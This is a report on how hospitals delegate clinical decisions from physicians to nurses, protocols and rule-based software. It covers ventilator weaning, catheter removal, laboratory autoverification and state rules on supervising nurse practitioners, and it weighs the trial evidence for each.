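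The trial by Krishnan and colleagues went a little further by letting staff start the breathing test without a physician's order. It found no benefit. The researchers assigned 299 patients in a 14-bed intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins to the protocol or to their physicians' judgement, according to whether the patient's hospital number was odd or even. The median time on the ventilator was 60.4 hours with the protocol and 68.0 without, a difference that could easily be chance. About three-quarters of patients in each group came off the machine successfully. Staff followed the protocol, carrying out the daily screen on 86 percent of the days it was due. But the trial was designed to detect a difference of a full day, so it could have missed a saving of a few hours.

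Krishnan and colleagues suggested that physicians in this unit already had time to notice which patients were ready. They calculated that the unit had about 9.5 physician-hours per bed per day, compared with 3.5 to 4.7 in three earlier trials where protocols had helped. The unit's physicians also filled in a printed template for each patient before the morning round, which may have prompted them to think about the ventilator. Krishnan and colleagues call both explanations speculative, but they fit another trial, described by Blackwood and colleagues. That trial covered two units, and the protocol clearly shortened ventilation only in the one where physicians had previously had no standard approach.

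The Johns Hopkins unit had kept one step for physicians, the order to take the patient off the ventilator, and waiting for that order caused some delay. Nurses were often reluctant to interrupt the morning round to ask for it, and interrupted physicians tended to put off the decision until they reached that patient. The last breathing test before removal therefore ran for a median of 3.0 hours in the protocol group and 1.6 hours in the other group. The researchers considered the delay clinically unimportant, but it postponed removal for patients who had already passed the test.

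*Nurse-led weaning protocols* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing who should decide, because it compares weaning led by nurses with weaning led by physicians. Nurse-led protocols shortened ventilation by an average of 1.78 days across five studies. But the review found only six studies. Three were not randomized, and the reviewers judged the three randomized trials, one of which had seven patients, to be at high risk of bias. In most of the studies, the nurses followed a protocol while the physicians relied on their own judgement, so the difference may be due to the protocol, regardless of who applied it.

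The protocol's content also matters. *Ventilation-Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* (2025) reviewed trials in children and found mixed results. In one trial that showed no benefit, staff had to turn the ventilator down to minimal settings before they could check whether a child was ready to come off it. The reviewers thought this requirement had prolonged ventilation. A physician might have skipped that step for a child who was obviously ready.

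### Catheters that physicians forget

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder, and the risk of infection grows the longer it stays in. Often it stays in without anyone deciding that it should. According to AHRQ's *Written reminders can reduce the length of time patients have urinary catheters*, over a third of attending physicians didn't know that their own patient had a catheter. If removal requires an order from one of these physicians, the catheter is likely to stay in for a long time. Many hospitals therefore let nurses remove the catheter once none of the listed reasons for having one applies.

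*Don't Have a Doubt, Get the Catheter Out* (Schiessler, Darwin and colleagues, 2019) described such a protocol in a children's intensive care unit in Omaha. The number of days patients spent with catheters fell by 28 percent within six months, and infections fell from 4.8 per 1,000 catheter days in 2017 to 0.8 in 2018. *Trial-Off-Catheter (TOC) protocol at Yishun community hospital* (Chng, Doctor and colleagues, 2025) reported that catheter use fell by 18 percent and the infection rate by 45 percent on three wards of the Singapore hospital.

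Both reports compare periods before and after the protocol began, without similar wards as a comparison. Hospitals often start a protocol when infections have been unusually high, and such a rate tends to fall the next year anyway. Staff also knew they were being watched, and in Singapore infection control nurses audited the wards every two weeks. The drop in catheter use is easier to believe than the drop in infections, because nurses remove catheters as part of the protocol, whereas infections are so rare in one unit that a few cases can change the rate.

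In Singapore, 77 percent of catheter removals under the protocol succeeded. Mistakes in removing a catheter are usually reversible because a nurse can normally put it back, but this isn't true for every patient. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* (2022), a set of US recommendations, advises hospitals to list exceptions, such as patients who have just had urological surgery or who needed a urologist to insert the catheter. For these patients, the nurse should wait for a physician's order.

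### Four hours to an antibiotic

A fixed rule can also lead staff to treat people who don't need treatment. In 2004, CMS and the Joint Commission began reporting how many of each hospital's pneumonia patients got antibiotics within four hours of arrival, replacing an earlier goal of eight hours. Large studies of past records had found fewer deaths among older patients who got antibiotics within four hours, though no randomized trial had tested the target.

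Under the four-hour target for giving antibiotics, physicians still made the diagnosis and chose the treatment, but they had less time to be sure. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared 518 patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first halves of 2003 and 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 percent, as intended. But the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 percent, and patients received more antibiotics on average. Mortality did not change significantly.

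A study of 548 admissions at a Baltimore hospital found much the same. The admission diagnosis was correct for 45.9 percent of patients under the eight-hour goal and 33.8 percent under the four-hour goal, according to O'Reilly (2008) in *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use*. O'Reilly also mentions a report that linked overuse of antibiotics under the target to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger.

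Dale Bratzler, who had helped produce the research behind faster treatment, told O'Reilly that the idea that the target pushed doctors toward diagnosing pneumonia "makes no sense at all". He noted that the Baltimore study covered one hospital and that a 2005 change removed patients from the count if the physician was uncertain of the diagnosis. Mark Metersky, who sat on an expert panel for CMS's pneumonia project, recalled that patients had once waited six, eight or ten hours for antibiotics and that some had died as a result. Both men have a point about the original problem, but diagnoses got worse at two hospitals over roughly the same years. The incentive was also lopsided, because giving a pneumonia patient antibiotics late counted against the hospital, while giving them unnecessarily to another patient did not. In 2008 CMS said it would move to a six-hour goal.

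The vaccine order relied on facts that were already in the record or that the patient could supply, whereas the antibiotic target relied on a diagnosis that physicians often couldn't make in four hours. A standing order for "patients with pneumonia" would have the same problem, and a nurse would have even less information than the physicians did.

### When a reminder is the better choice

McDonald was enthusiastic about standing orders for vaccines, cholesterol tests and mammograms, but he told Baker that automatic orders wouldn't work for complex decisions, such as whether to recommend a statin (a cholesterol drug) to someone with liver disease. A physician has to weigh the benefit to the heart against the state of the liver, and a list of criteria may not be enough to decide. With a reminder, the physician is prompted to consider the question but still makes the decision.

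His group's 2001 trial also covered two treatments of this kind, heparin to prevent blood clots and aspirin at discharge. Reminders raised heparin orders from 18.9 to 32.2 percent of eligible patients and aspirin orders from 27.6 to 36.4 percent. Both drugs can cause bleeding, so some of the physicians who declined were probably right to. Reminders can also help physicians show restraint. CIDRAP News' *Computerized stewardship prompt linked to improved antibiotic prescribing in 2 trials* describes large randomized trials in which hospital software encouraged physicians to start patients with pneumonia or urinary infections on standard antibiotics instead of broader ones, though the physicians still made the choice.

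For any given order, a hospital has to weigh the harm that physician review prevents against the care that patients miss because of it. In Indianapolis, requiring review meant about 20 fewer pneumococcal vaccinations for every 100 eligible patients. Keeping it would make sense only if it prevented more harm in those 100 patients than the 20 vaccinations would have, which is hard to imagine when nurses had already checked the patients for allergies. The case for removing review is stronger when staff can check the criteria in the record or by asking the patient, when a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo, and when busy physicians usually leave the task undone. Removing review gained little where physicians were already doing the task promptly, as at Johns Hopkins.

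The lisinopril renewal from the earlier example is borderline by that standard, because a nurse can read the criteria from the chart but a mistake can be serious.

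## Computers that issue or carry out clinical instructions

The vaccination computer in Indianapolis only identified which patients were due for a vaccine, and a nurse spoke to each patient before giving it. Some intensive care software calculates a new treatment setting many times a day. A nurse or therapist may be able to refuse each instruction, or the computer may adjust the ventilator or drug pump directly. Hospital laboratories use software to send out test results that nobody in the laboratory has read.

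### Ventilator instructions at LDS Hospital

The best documented of these systems began as a way to keep a clinical trial fair. In the 1980s, Alan Morris, Thomas East and their colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City planned to test a new treatment for a severe form of lung failure, in which a machine outside the body removes carbon dioxide from the blood. Doctors elsewhere had reported that 77 percent of their patients survived with the treatment, compared with the usual rate of about 10 percent, but they had no control group. The Utah team worried that staff would give extra attention to patients on such unusual equipment. *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) reports that the team wrote protocols so that both groups in the trial would get equally intensive care.

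Fourteen physicians and nurses wrote the rules for managing a patient's oxygen, which took up about 25 pages of flow diagrams and about 12,000 lines of code. The team found it harder to get physicians to agree on one set of rules than to program the rules, because each physician had to give up habits of personal style.

The program ran when a new measurement of the patient's blood oxygen came in. It combined the measurement with the ventilator settings, vital signs and other data in the hospital's records, applied the rules, and displayed one instruction on a bedside terminal. The instruction might be to raise the oxygen in the patient's air supply from 50 to 60 percent, or to change nothing for a while. The unit's ordinary staff, rather than a research team, then followed the instruction or declined to.

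Staff could override an instruction if the protocol didn't cover the patient's problem, the patient needed help immediately, or staff saw a medical reason to challenge it. They could also suspend the whole protocol, for example during surgery or dialysis. The hospital expected staff to follow each instruction unless they had a reason not to, so the instructions were closer to orders than to advice.

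Between September 1987 and May 1991, the program issued 21,347 instructions for 80 patients, and staff followed 89.7 percent of them. Staff followed only 64 percent of the instructions for the first eight patients, compared with 92 percent for the other 72.

Refusals helped the team correct the rules. When a physician challenged the protocol's logic, the whole team discussed the objection and settled it. Two researchers also reviewed every faulty instruction and every sound one that staff hadn't followed, and recorded the cause. Software errors affected 7.2 percent of instructions for the first eight patients and 0.8 percent after that. Staff departures from sound instructions fell from 7.6 to 0.5 percent. Compliance dipped when the team added rules or new staff joined the unit.

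Bad data was harder to fix. It affected 7.5 percent of instructions at first and 4.2 percent later. If a therapist changed the ventilator settings but was too busy to record the change, the program worked from the old settings. If a therapist typed 5 instead of 25 for a pressure setting, the instructions would be wrong until someone corrected the entry. Staff often caught these mistakes because they had learned to predict the program's instructions. When an instruction surprised them, they checked the record, corrected it and ran the program again.

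The protocols also worked outside the hospital where they were written. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999) reported a randomized trial with 200 patients at 10 US medical centers, where staff followed 94 percent of 38,546 instructions. Survival and time in intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest increase or decrease in deaths. Patients treated under the protocol had less lung injury from overstretching and somewhat less failure of other organs, although the organ result was barely statistically significant.

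Intermountain, the hospital system that includes LDS, later used computerized ventilator protocols in all its adult intensive care units. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* reports that a physician orders the protocol for a patient, the software proposes each change, and a respiratory therapist usually makes the final decision. As with Vanderbilt's electrolyte protocol, the physician decides once that the protocol suits the patient.

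### Insulin, and a target that turned out to be wrong

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and nurses have to keep adjusting their insulin. This task suits an explicit protocol. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* defines an explicit protocol as one detailed enough that different clinicians with the same patient data would give the same treatment. A protocol for a real patient soon needs so many if-then rules that only a computer can apply them reliably.

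In Groningen, the Netherlands, Vogelzang, Zijlstra and Nijsten (*Design and implementation of GRIP*, 2005) built a program that takes each new blood sugar reading from the laboratory's database and asks the nurse for a few more facts about the patient. It then recommends a new rate for the insulin pump and a time for the next reading.

Clinicians followed the Utah group's insulin program about as often as its ventilator protocols. In *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2008), staff in four intensive care units followed between 91 and 98 percent of its recommendations. The program aimed to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110 milligrams per deciliter. At one hospital, 39 percent of readings fell in that range, compared with 21 percent under a simple written guideline. At another, 42 percent did, compared with 28 percent under a paper protocol. The program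 was clearly better by this measure, though most readings still missed the target.

But the target was probably a mistake for most of these patients. A year later NICE-SUGAR, a randomized trial with about 6,000 intensive care patients, found that 27.5 percent died within 90 days when staff aimed for 81 to 108, compared with 24.9 percent when they aimed for 180 or less. That trial didn't test the Utah software, and the harm may depend on how the insulin is given. Still, a nurse who carefully checked every recommendation could not have noticed a difference of 2.6 deaths per 100 patients, which only a large trial could detect. High compliance with a protocol shows that staff found its instructions acceptable, but it is weak evidence that its target is right.

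### Good rules or weak checking?

A compliance rate of 94 percent doesn't show whether staff were checking the instructions, as with the two physicians who agreed with their computer equally often. Henderson and colleagues came closest to an answer by examining whether staff treated correct and incorrect instructions differently for 12 of their patients. They counted an instruction as correct if it matched what the paper version of the protocol would have produced, so an "incorrect" one wasn't necessarily bad for the patient.

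| Type of instruction | Correct instructions that staff followed | Incorrect instructions that staff followed |
|---|---|---|
| Increase treatment | 723 of 742 (97%) | 18 of 87 (21%) |
| Reduce treatment | 1,062 of 1,102 (96%) | 49 of 182 (27%) |
| Wait | 493 of 493 (100%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| All | 2,278 of 2,337 (97%) | 82 of 300 (27%) |

The last column is the totals in Henderson and colleagues' tables minus the correct instructions. It shows that staff were reviewing the instructions, since people who accepted everything would have followed correct and faulty ones equally often. Staff didn't follow 277 instructions, and 218 of those were faulty.

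Even so, staff followed 82 faulty instructions in a dozen patients. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that staff might seem to have followed the computer blindly, but argued against this. They said that many of the 82 instructions may have been medically reasonable anyway, that the steps were small, and that nobody reported a clinical error caused by the protocol. They also argued that such experienced staff were unlikely to follow an instruction that went against good judgement, and that patients had done well, with 39 percent survival in the clinical trial compared with 9 percent in earlier patients.

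The first of these reasons is convincing, but small steps are also easy to accept without much thought. An absence of reported errors is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed them. The appeal to the staff's experience is circular, because it relies on what the figures were supposed to test. The evidence on survival was a comparison with earlier patients, the same kind of evidence that had led the Utah team to run a controlled trial.

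Staff followed about half of the faulty instructions to wait, compared with a quarter of the faulty instructions to change something. There were only 31 faulty instructions to wait, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger. But a gap makes sense, because a nurse who agrees that the patient should wait does the same thing as a nurse who hasn't looked at the screen. To catch the mistake, somebody has to decide to act despite the instruction.

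Staff refused the Utah group's instructions most often when the stakes were high. In *Evaluation of compliance with a computerized protocol*, Randolph, Clemmer and colleagues (1998) studied a program for weaning patients off the ventilator and had it record whether staff accepted each instruction and then carried it out. Staff followed 1,321 of 1,394 instructions. They explicitly refused 42, and 23 of those were instructions to take out the breathing tube, which is much harder to reverse than a small change in pressure. Only nine patients took part, but the pattern suggests that staff were thinking about what they were accepting.

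Refusing a computer's advice more often isn't necessarily better, and in one trial the power to overrule software appears to have done little for patients. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports on this trial, in which nurses in Leuven and Amsterdam used insulin software for 777 patients. Staff made a minor change to the software's advice at 1.15 percent of blood sugar readings and a major one at 0.70 percent. The researchers considered only 14 of the 147 major changes justified, and staff had made two of those 14 to prevent dangerously low blood sugar.

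That count leaves out any bad advice that staff accepted, so a hospital that examines only refusals won't learn whether its staff object too little. The nurses in *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* objected more, changing 23 of 194 insulin recommendations, or 12 percent. They lowered the dose in 15 of the 23 cases, once from 6 units an hour to 3. Presumably they feared low blood sugar more than high, which is reasonable at a bedside, whether or not every change was necessary.

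So the high compliance at LDS mostly reflected good rules. Staff did check the instructions, but they missed some errors. They also had unusual advantages: some of their colleagues had written the rules, the unit had used them on paper first, and staff knew them well enough to predict the next instruction. A hospital that buys similar software and installs it over a weekend could reach the same 94 percent compliance without any of these advantages.

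### When the computer controls the infusion

Surgeons at the University of Alabama in Birmingham let a computer carry out some treatment itself. This is closed-loop control, in which a machine measures something about the patient, compares it with a rule or target, and adjusts the treatment without waiting for a person. The Utah protocols were open-loop, because a person had to make each change.

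Sheppard, Kouchoukos and Kirklin (1973), in *The digital computer in surgical intensive care automation*, explained that the number of patients needing heart surgery was growing faster than the number of nurses qualified to care for them. The surgeons hoped automation would let the existing nurses look after more patients without lowering the quality of care.

*Automated treatment of critically ill patients following operation* (Sheppard, Kouchoukos and colleagues, 1968) describes a system in which bedside sensors sent measurements to an IBM 1800 computer, which applied the team's rules and controlled the infusion of blood. The paper reports on the first 124 patients, treated between July 1967 and March 1968. *Automated Patient Care Following Cardiac Surgery* (Kouchoukos, Sheppard and Kirklin, 1971) describes a four-bed unit where the computer also controlled fluids and mannitol, a drug that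 makes the kidneys produce more urine. The computer also generated the orders for care before and after the operation, based on the patient's body surface area.

By February 1973, the unit had used the system for 2,750 patients. A hospital wouldn't keep using a system on so many patients if it was obviously harming them, but the number doesn't show whether they did better than they would have if nurses had adjusted the infusions.

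The surgeons accepted the computer's authority when they approved the rules, not at each adjustment. A nurse in a four-bed unit could presumably still stop a running infusion, but would first have to notice that something was wrong. A nurse who gets an instruction on a screen has a moment to consider it before anything happens.

Staff can keep more of the decision even in a closed loop. *Hypertensive crisis managed by computer-controlled infusion of sodium nitroprusside* (Hammond, Kirkendall and Calfee, 1979) describes 12 cases of dangerously high blood pressure treated using a computer. Staff started the drug by hand, chose the target pressure and only then handed over to the computer, which compared the patient's pressure with the target every two minutes. The drug acts and wears off quickly, so the computer could measure the effect of one change before making another.

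Later trials found that closed loops kept patients closer to the target than ordinary care did. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a review, includes a 2022 trial in which a computer gave norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to 20 patients after heart surgery. They spent less of their first two hours in intensive care with low blood pressure than 17 patients whose staff adjusted the drug by hand. In an earlier trial with patients in septic shock, shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours when a computer reduced the drug, compared with 57.5 hours with ordinary care. Both trials were small, and the 2022 trial measured only blood pressure, which the computer was controlling.

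Ventilators can work the same way. In France, Dojat, Brochard and colleagues turned expert rules for weaning patients off ventilators into a program that adjusted the machine's support in real time (*A knowledge-based system for assisted ventilation of patients in intensive care units*, 1992). With such a program, nobody has to wait for a physician before each reduction in support.

*Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* later reviewed 51 randomized trials of closed-loop ventilation and found that the machines were better than staff at managing settings important for protecting the lungs, with few reports of harm. Several trials also showed signs of better patient outcomes, but the reviewers warned that these trials may have been too small to be reliable.

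The benefit may also depend on how much the patient is breathing unaided. According to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, a trial in four Dutch and Swiss units switched patients between three hours of closed-loop ventilation and three hours of conventional ventilation. The closed loop reduced the mechanical energy delivered to the lungs in patients who weren't breathing for themselves, but made no difference in the group as a whole. Weaning concerns patients who are starting to breathe for themselves, so this result gives little support for automating it. The evidence for children is at an earlier stage. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A computer-driven ventilator liberation protocol in pediatric patients*, ran a pilot at a hospital in Chongqing to see whether a larger trial of automated weaning would be feasible.

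### Test results that nobody reads

A laboratory has to check a blood test result before sending it to the physician, because the sample may have been damaged or mislabeled, or the analyzer may have malfunctioned. Traditionally, a technologist or a specialist in laboratory medicine reads each result. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* lists what this person may consider, including the patient's age and diagnosis, when staff took the sample, and whether the result has changed a lot since the last test. Reviewers weigh these factors differently and get tired.

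With autoverification, software does this check and releases the result if it passes. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* bases its definition on a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes laboratory standards. Under that definition, the laboratory's medical staff must establish, document and test the rules the software applies.

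Suppose the woman in the renewal example has her potassium tested after starting spironolactone, and the result is 4.9, up from 4.1. The software first checks for warnings from the analyzer, such as one about burst blood cells, which leak potassium and can falsely raise the result. It then compares 4.9 with the laboratory's limits, and the result passes because it is in the normal range. Finally, a "delta check" compares it with the earlier 4.1. If the laboratory has set the limit for a change at 0.5, the software holds the result for a technologist to review. If the limit is 1.0, the software sends the result to her physician without anyone in the laboratory seeing it.

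Laboratories commonly release about three-quarters of samples this way, although the rate depends on what they count. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* followed 83,699 blood-clotting samples in 2017. Individual tests passed 91 to 96 percent of the time, but only 79 percent of samples passed, because a sample had several tests and one failure held the whole sample.

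At a much larger laboratory, described in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, the software applies 25,487 rules and assesses 87 percent of all reports. It produces about 80,000 reports a day automatically, which seems to be a little under a third of the 250,000 it assesses. For the others it gives staff a recommendation, so it has authority over only some of the reports it assesses.

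Laboratories have clearer rules for this than hospitals have for most clinical software. US federal law requires a laboratory's director to approve, sign and date procedures before staff use them. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, also asks for the director's signed approval of autoverification. Both the College and an international standard, ISO 15189, require laboratories to test the system before using it, and the College requires new tests after any change that could affect the autoverification rules.

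*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of such testing at the team's laboratory in Hatay, Turkey. The team based its criteria on the CLSI guideline and compared three ways of setting the limits: the normal range, the normal range widened to allow for measurement error, and a range that excluded only the lowest and highest 2 percent of results. They tried the system on 720 test cases and then on 194,520 real reports.

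A laboratory can also run a sampling audit, in which people reread some of the results that the software has passed. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of the 4,540 results passed during a trial run and found none that the software should have held. Finding no errors in 151 results is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2 percent. The software passed 43,224 samples in the next three months, so at that rate it could have made as many as 860 mistakes.

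The College also requires a record of which results the software released, and a procedure for suspending autoverification quickly. If a laboratory discovers a faulty rule, the record lets it find the affected patients. Suspension is difficult because staff then have to review every result. The clotting laboratory's staff would have to review all samples instead of 21 percent, nearly five times the work. A laboratory that has reduced its staff since installing the software might hesitate to switch it off when it should.

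### Fixed rules and narrow inputs

The systems in Utah, Alabama and the laboratories apply rules that people wrote and can read. The same data produce the same instruction until someone changes the rule, so a team can learn a lot by trying the system on test cases before using it on patients. The team can usually trace a faulty instruction to a particular rule or piece of data. The two researchers at LDS explained all but 1.5 percent of the faulty instructions this way.

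These systems also use few inputs, mostly numbers, which makes them easier to test, but the software can't account for anything that isn't in the data. At LDS, turning a patient over in bed could briefly lower the oxygen reading, and the program would issue instructions as if the patient were getting worse. The hospital told staff to ignore these instructions and run the program again once the patient had settled. A closed loop needs a rule for such temporary changes, or a person watching, because nobody checks the instruction before the machine acts.

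Morris has since argued for more automation. In an abstract for the *2023 MCBK global meeting*, he wrote that clinicians still approve almost every intervention, and that the limits and biases of human thinking keep patients from getting consistently good care. His group's results support his point about consistency, since a program applies the same rule at any hour.

But the LDS team also found decisions that it couldn't turn into rules. One step in the protocol was a question for staff, "Is paralysis needed?", meaning whether to give the patient a drug that stops all muscle movement so that the ventilator can do its work. Physicians made this decision regularly, but the team hadn't managed to define which facts and assumptions went into it, so whoever was at the bedside had to decide.

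## Delegation, scope of practice and supervision that exists on paper

American nursing rules also require nurses to retain the judgement when they delegate a task. Many states require a physician to oversee nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. That physician may look at only a small share of the nurse practitioner's cases, and many nurse practitioners report that no one reviews their records.

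### What a nurse may delegate

In 2019, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which represents the state regulators, and the American Nurses Association (ANA) adopted the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* for use where state nursing law does not address the matter. The guidelines define delegation as letting someone perform a specific nursing task outside their usual job. Before delegating, a nurse goes through the "five rights": the right task, circumstance, person, directions and communication, and supervision and evaluation.

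Suppose a nurse wants a nursing assistant to test a diabetic patient's blood sugar with a finger prick, in a hospital where assistants don't normally do this. It is the right task if the hospital's written policies allow assistants to do it. The circumstance is right only while the patient is stable. If the patient becomes confused, the assistant must tell the nurse, who then decides again whether to delegate. The right person has trained for this test and shown that they can do it. The nurse's directions must cover which readings to report and how soon, and the assistant has to accept the task. The nurse must remain available and afterwards follow up with both the assistant and the patient.

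The assistant can't change how the test is done without consulting the nurse, and can't pass the job to a colleague. An assistant who doesn't feel ready should refuse the job. An assistant who accepts is responsible for the test, while the nurse remains accountable for the patient.

The nurse still decides what a low reading means for a particular patient, because the guidelines rule out delegating clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. They give little reason for this except that the nurse at the bedside is best placed to assess the patient's needs. Another reason is probably that judgement is hard to supervise. A nurse who doubts a reading can repeat the test, but if the assistant decides the patient looks well enough and says nothing, the nurse has nothing to check.

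A nurse who follows a standing order is in much the same position as the assistant, so the order's criteria have to leave little to interpretation.

### Why a hospital can narrow a nurse's role but not widen it

State law sets each profession's scope of practice, and an employer can only narrow it. The Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission, Washington State's nursing regulator, advises in *Standing Orders* (2021) that a facility's policies may restrict what nurses do but may not expand their scope of practice. A hospital could therefore forbid its nurses to start potassium without a physician's order, even where the law allows them to, but it couldn't authorize them to practice medicine, however experienced they were.

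Money is presumably one reason for this asymmetry. Employers save when cheaper staff take over a physician's work, so if employers could lift the limit themselves, it would protect patients least where the savings were greatest. A hospital policy may also not protect the nurse from discipline. Under the Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Collaborative Practice*, the state's nursing and medical boards can each discipline their own licensees for breaking the rules, whatever agreement the nurse and physician have signed.

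Under Missouri's rules, the amount of judgement that a physician can delegate also depends on the nurse's scope of practice. A registered nurse may treat patients only under a document that describes a specific sequence of orders, steps or procedures, and may never prescribe drugs or make a medical diagnosis. A nurse practitioner's document only has to be specific to the conditions that the nurse practitioner and the physician treat, so the nurse practitioner decides what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it. Neither nurse may delegate the treatment to someone else.

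### What the supervising physician signs

A nurse practitioner's document is usually called a collaborative practice agreement, though the name varies by state. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 states and Washington, D.C., as allowing nurse practitioners full practice and 23 as limiting it. Texas requires nurse practitioners to have a written protocol with a physician for their whole careers, according to the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025).

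The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *Nurse Protocol Agreements Pursuant to O.C.G.A. Section 43-34-25* requires each agreement to name the drugs, treatments and tests that the nurse may order, the number of refills, and the situations in which the physician has to see the patient. The physician must work in a comparable specialty and be available for immediate consultation, or name another physician who is. By signing, the physician becomes responsible for every medical act the nurse performs under the agreement.

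Few states say exactly how much of the nurse's work the physician must check afterwards. *Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)*, from the commercial vendor Single Aim Health, counts four states that set both an amount and a frequency, and 16 that leave both to the agreement. It omits Mississippi from the four, although the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure's *Quality Improvement* rule sets a monthly quota. The table compares Mississippi with Georgia, Missouri and Tennessee, whose figures come from the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' October 2016 guidance, *Physician Supervision of PAs and APNs*. Controlled drugs are those the law restricts because people may misuse them.

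| State | Records the physician must review | Time in person, with some exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | All patients prescribed controlled drugs, at least quarterly; all adverse outcomes, within 30 days; 10% of the rest, at least yearly | Observe the nurse at work once a year |
| Missouri | 10% of all services; 20% of cases with a controlled drug prescription | On site every two weeks if the nurse diagnoses and starts treatment |
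| Tennessee | 20% of charts; all cases with a controlled drug prescription, within 10 days | Visit each remote site every 30 days |
| Mississippi | 10% of the month's patients or 20 charts, whichever is less | Meet every quarter |

These quotas are sampling audits, so they can't stop a bad prescription before the patient takes the drug. They are better at finding bad habits than single mistakes. If the physician picks charts at random, a 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of including any one mistake. If the nurse has made the same mistake with 20 patients, the sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of those charts, though the physician still has to notice the mistake.

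Mississippi requires a random sample of charts, which the physician or the record software may choose. But it requires no more than 20 charts a month, so a nurse practitioner who sees 400 patients in that time needs reviews for only 5 percent of them. Under rules that the state's Occupational Licensing Review Commission approved in 2018, each patient the physician and nurse practitioner discussed that month also counts as one chart review. This gives nurse practitioners a reason to ask for help, but it replaces random charts with cases they already had doubts about. A random chart is more likely to reveal a problem that the nurse practitioner didn't recognize.

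Limits on how many people one physician supervises help keep reviews feasible. Georgia generally allows the equivalent of eight nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In its 2016 guidance, Tennessee set no general limit but told physicians to take on only as many as they could properly review. A nurse practitioner who sees 20 patients a day produces about 100 charts a week. A physician supervising ten of them would have to read 200 of their roughly 1,000 weekly charts, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each.

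States have also limited how far supervising physicians can be from the clinicians they supervise. Missouri generally required the physician to be within 75 miles by road. Lashly & Baer's *No More Mileage Radius?* (2024) reported that regulators proposed dropping this limit in February 2024. It was gone by that December. Mississippi kept a 75-mile threshold but in 2018 exempted primary care physicians who met certain conditions, including using electronic records and practicing at least 20 hours a week in the state. A version of the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure's definitions does not count chart review toward those hours, perhaps to deny the exemption to physicians who do little except supervise.

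If the physician dies or leaves, a Georgia nurse practitioner with no designated substitute loses the authority to prescribe until a new agreement reaches the board. Under Mississippi's 2018 rules, the medical licensing board or its designee can serve as the collaborating physician for 90 days, with a possible extension. Mississippi's approach is better for patients, who would otherwise suddenly lose their clinic. But a role that a state board can fill at short notice can't depend much on knowing the nurse's patients.

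### Pharmacists and refill protocols

Pharmacists can also manage drug treatment under a protocol that a physician has signed. A Missouri rule reproduced by Justia, a legal database, requires the physician to review the pharmacist's work at least every three months and the protocol every year. In a hospital or similar organization, a committee that includes a physician may do the quarterly review. As of March 2024, the rule limited how far away the physician could practice.

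Clinics often use standing orders for refills, and Washington's advisory opinion lists this as one of their uses. The regulator advises clinics to write down who qualifies, who doesn't, and when the nurse must contact a prescriber. The nurse must follow the order as written, consult a prescriber before departing from it, and record any decision not to use it.

A nurse or pharmacist who noticed the spironolactone in the lisinopril example should therefore escalate the case, because a refill protocol doesn't authorize them to decide that the combination is safe. (Utah now lets an AI system handle some renewals, in pilots that a later section describes.)

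In Washington, nobody may dispense a Schedule II drug under a standing order. Schedule II is the most tightly controlled category that doctors can prescribe, and it includes Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

### What supervised nurses report

*The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019) reports the largest survey of how these agreements work in practice. It covered 8,701 nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses in states that restrict at least one such role, and about 6,270 of them had an agreement with a physician. Among those who answered each question, 50 percent communicated with their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and 62 percent did so by phone, text or email. Only 57 percent said that the physician reviewed their patients'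 medical records.

Some of the remaining 43 percent may have worked where no rule required a review, so the figure isn't a count of broken rules. The 57 percent probably overstates real supervision, since a nurse can know that a physician signed the charts without knowing whether the physician read them.

But in the previous month, 94 percent of these nurses had discussed at least one patient with a member of their physician team, and 79 percent had referred one. Nurses often seem to get help from whichever physician is available, who may not be the one who signed the agreement.

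One in five nurses said that they or their employer paid the physician a fee. Martin and Alexander wrote that fees often exceeded $6,000 a year and could reach $50,000, and Campaign for Action's *New Research Findings* (2019), from a group that promotes a larger role for nurses, repeated the $6,000 figure. Of the 213 nurses who paid a monthly fee themselves and gave the amount, 96 paid more than $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Those 96 were about 1.5 percent of everyone with an agreement. The median fee among the 213 was $500 a month. The survey's analysis of amounts left out fees that employers paid, so we can't tell how large those usually were.

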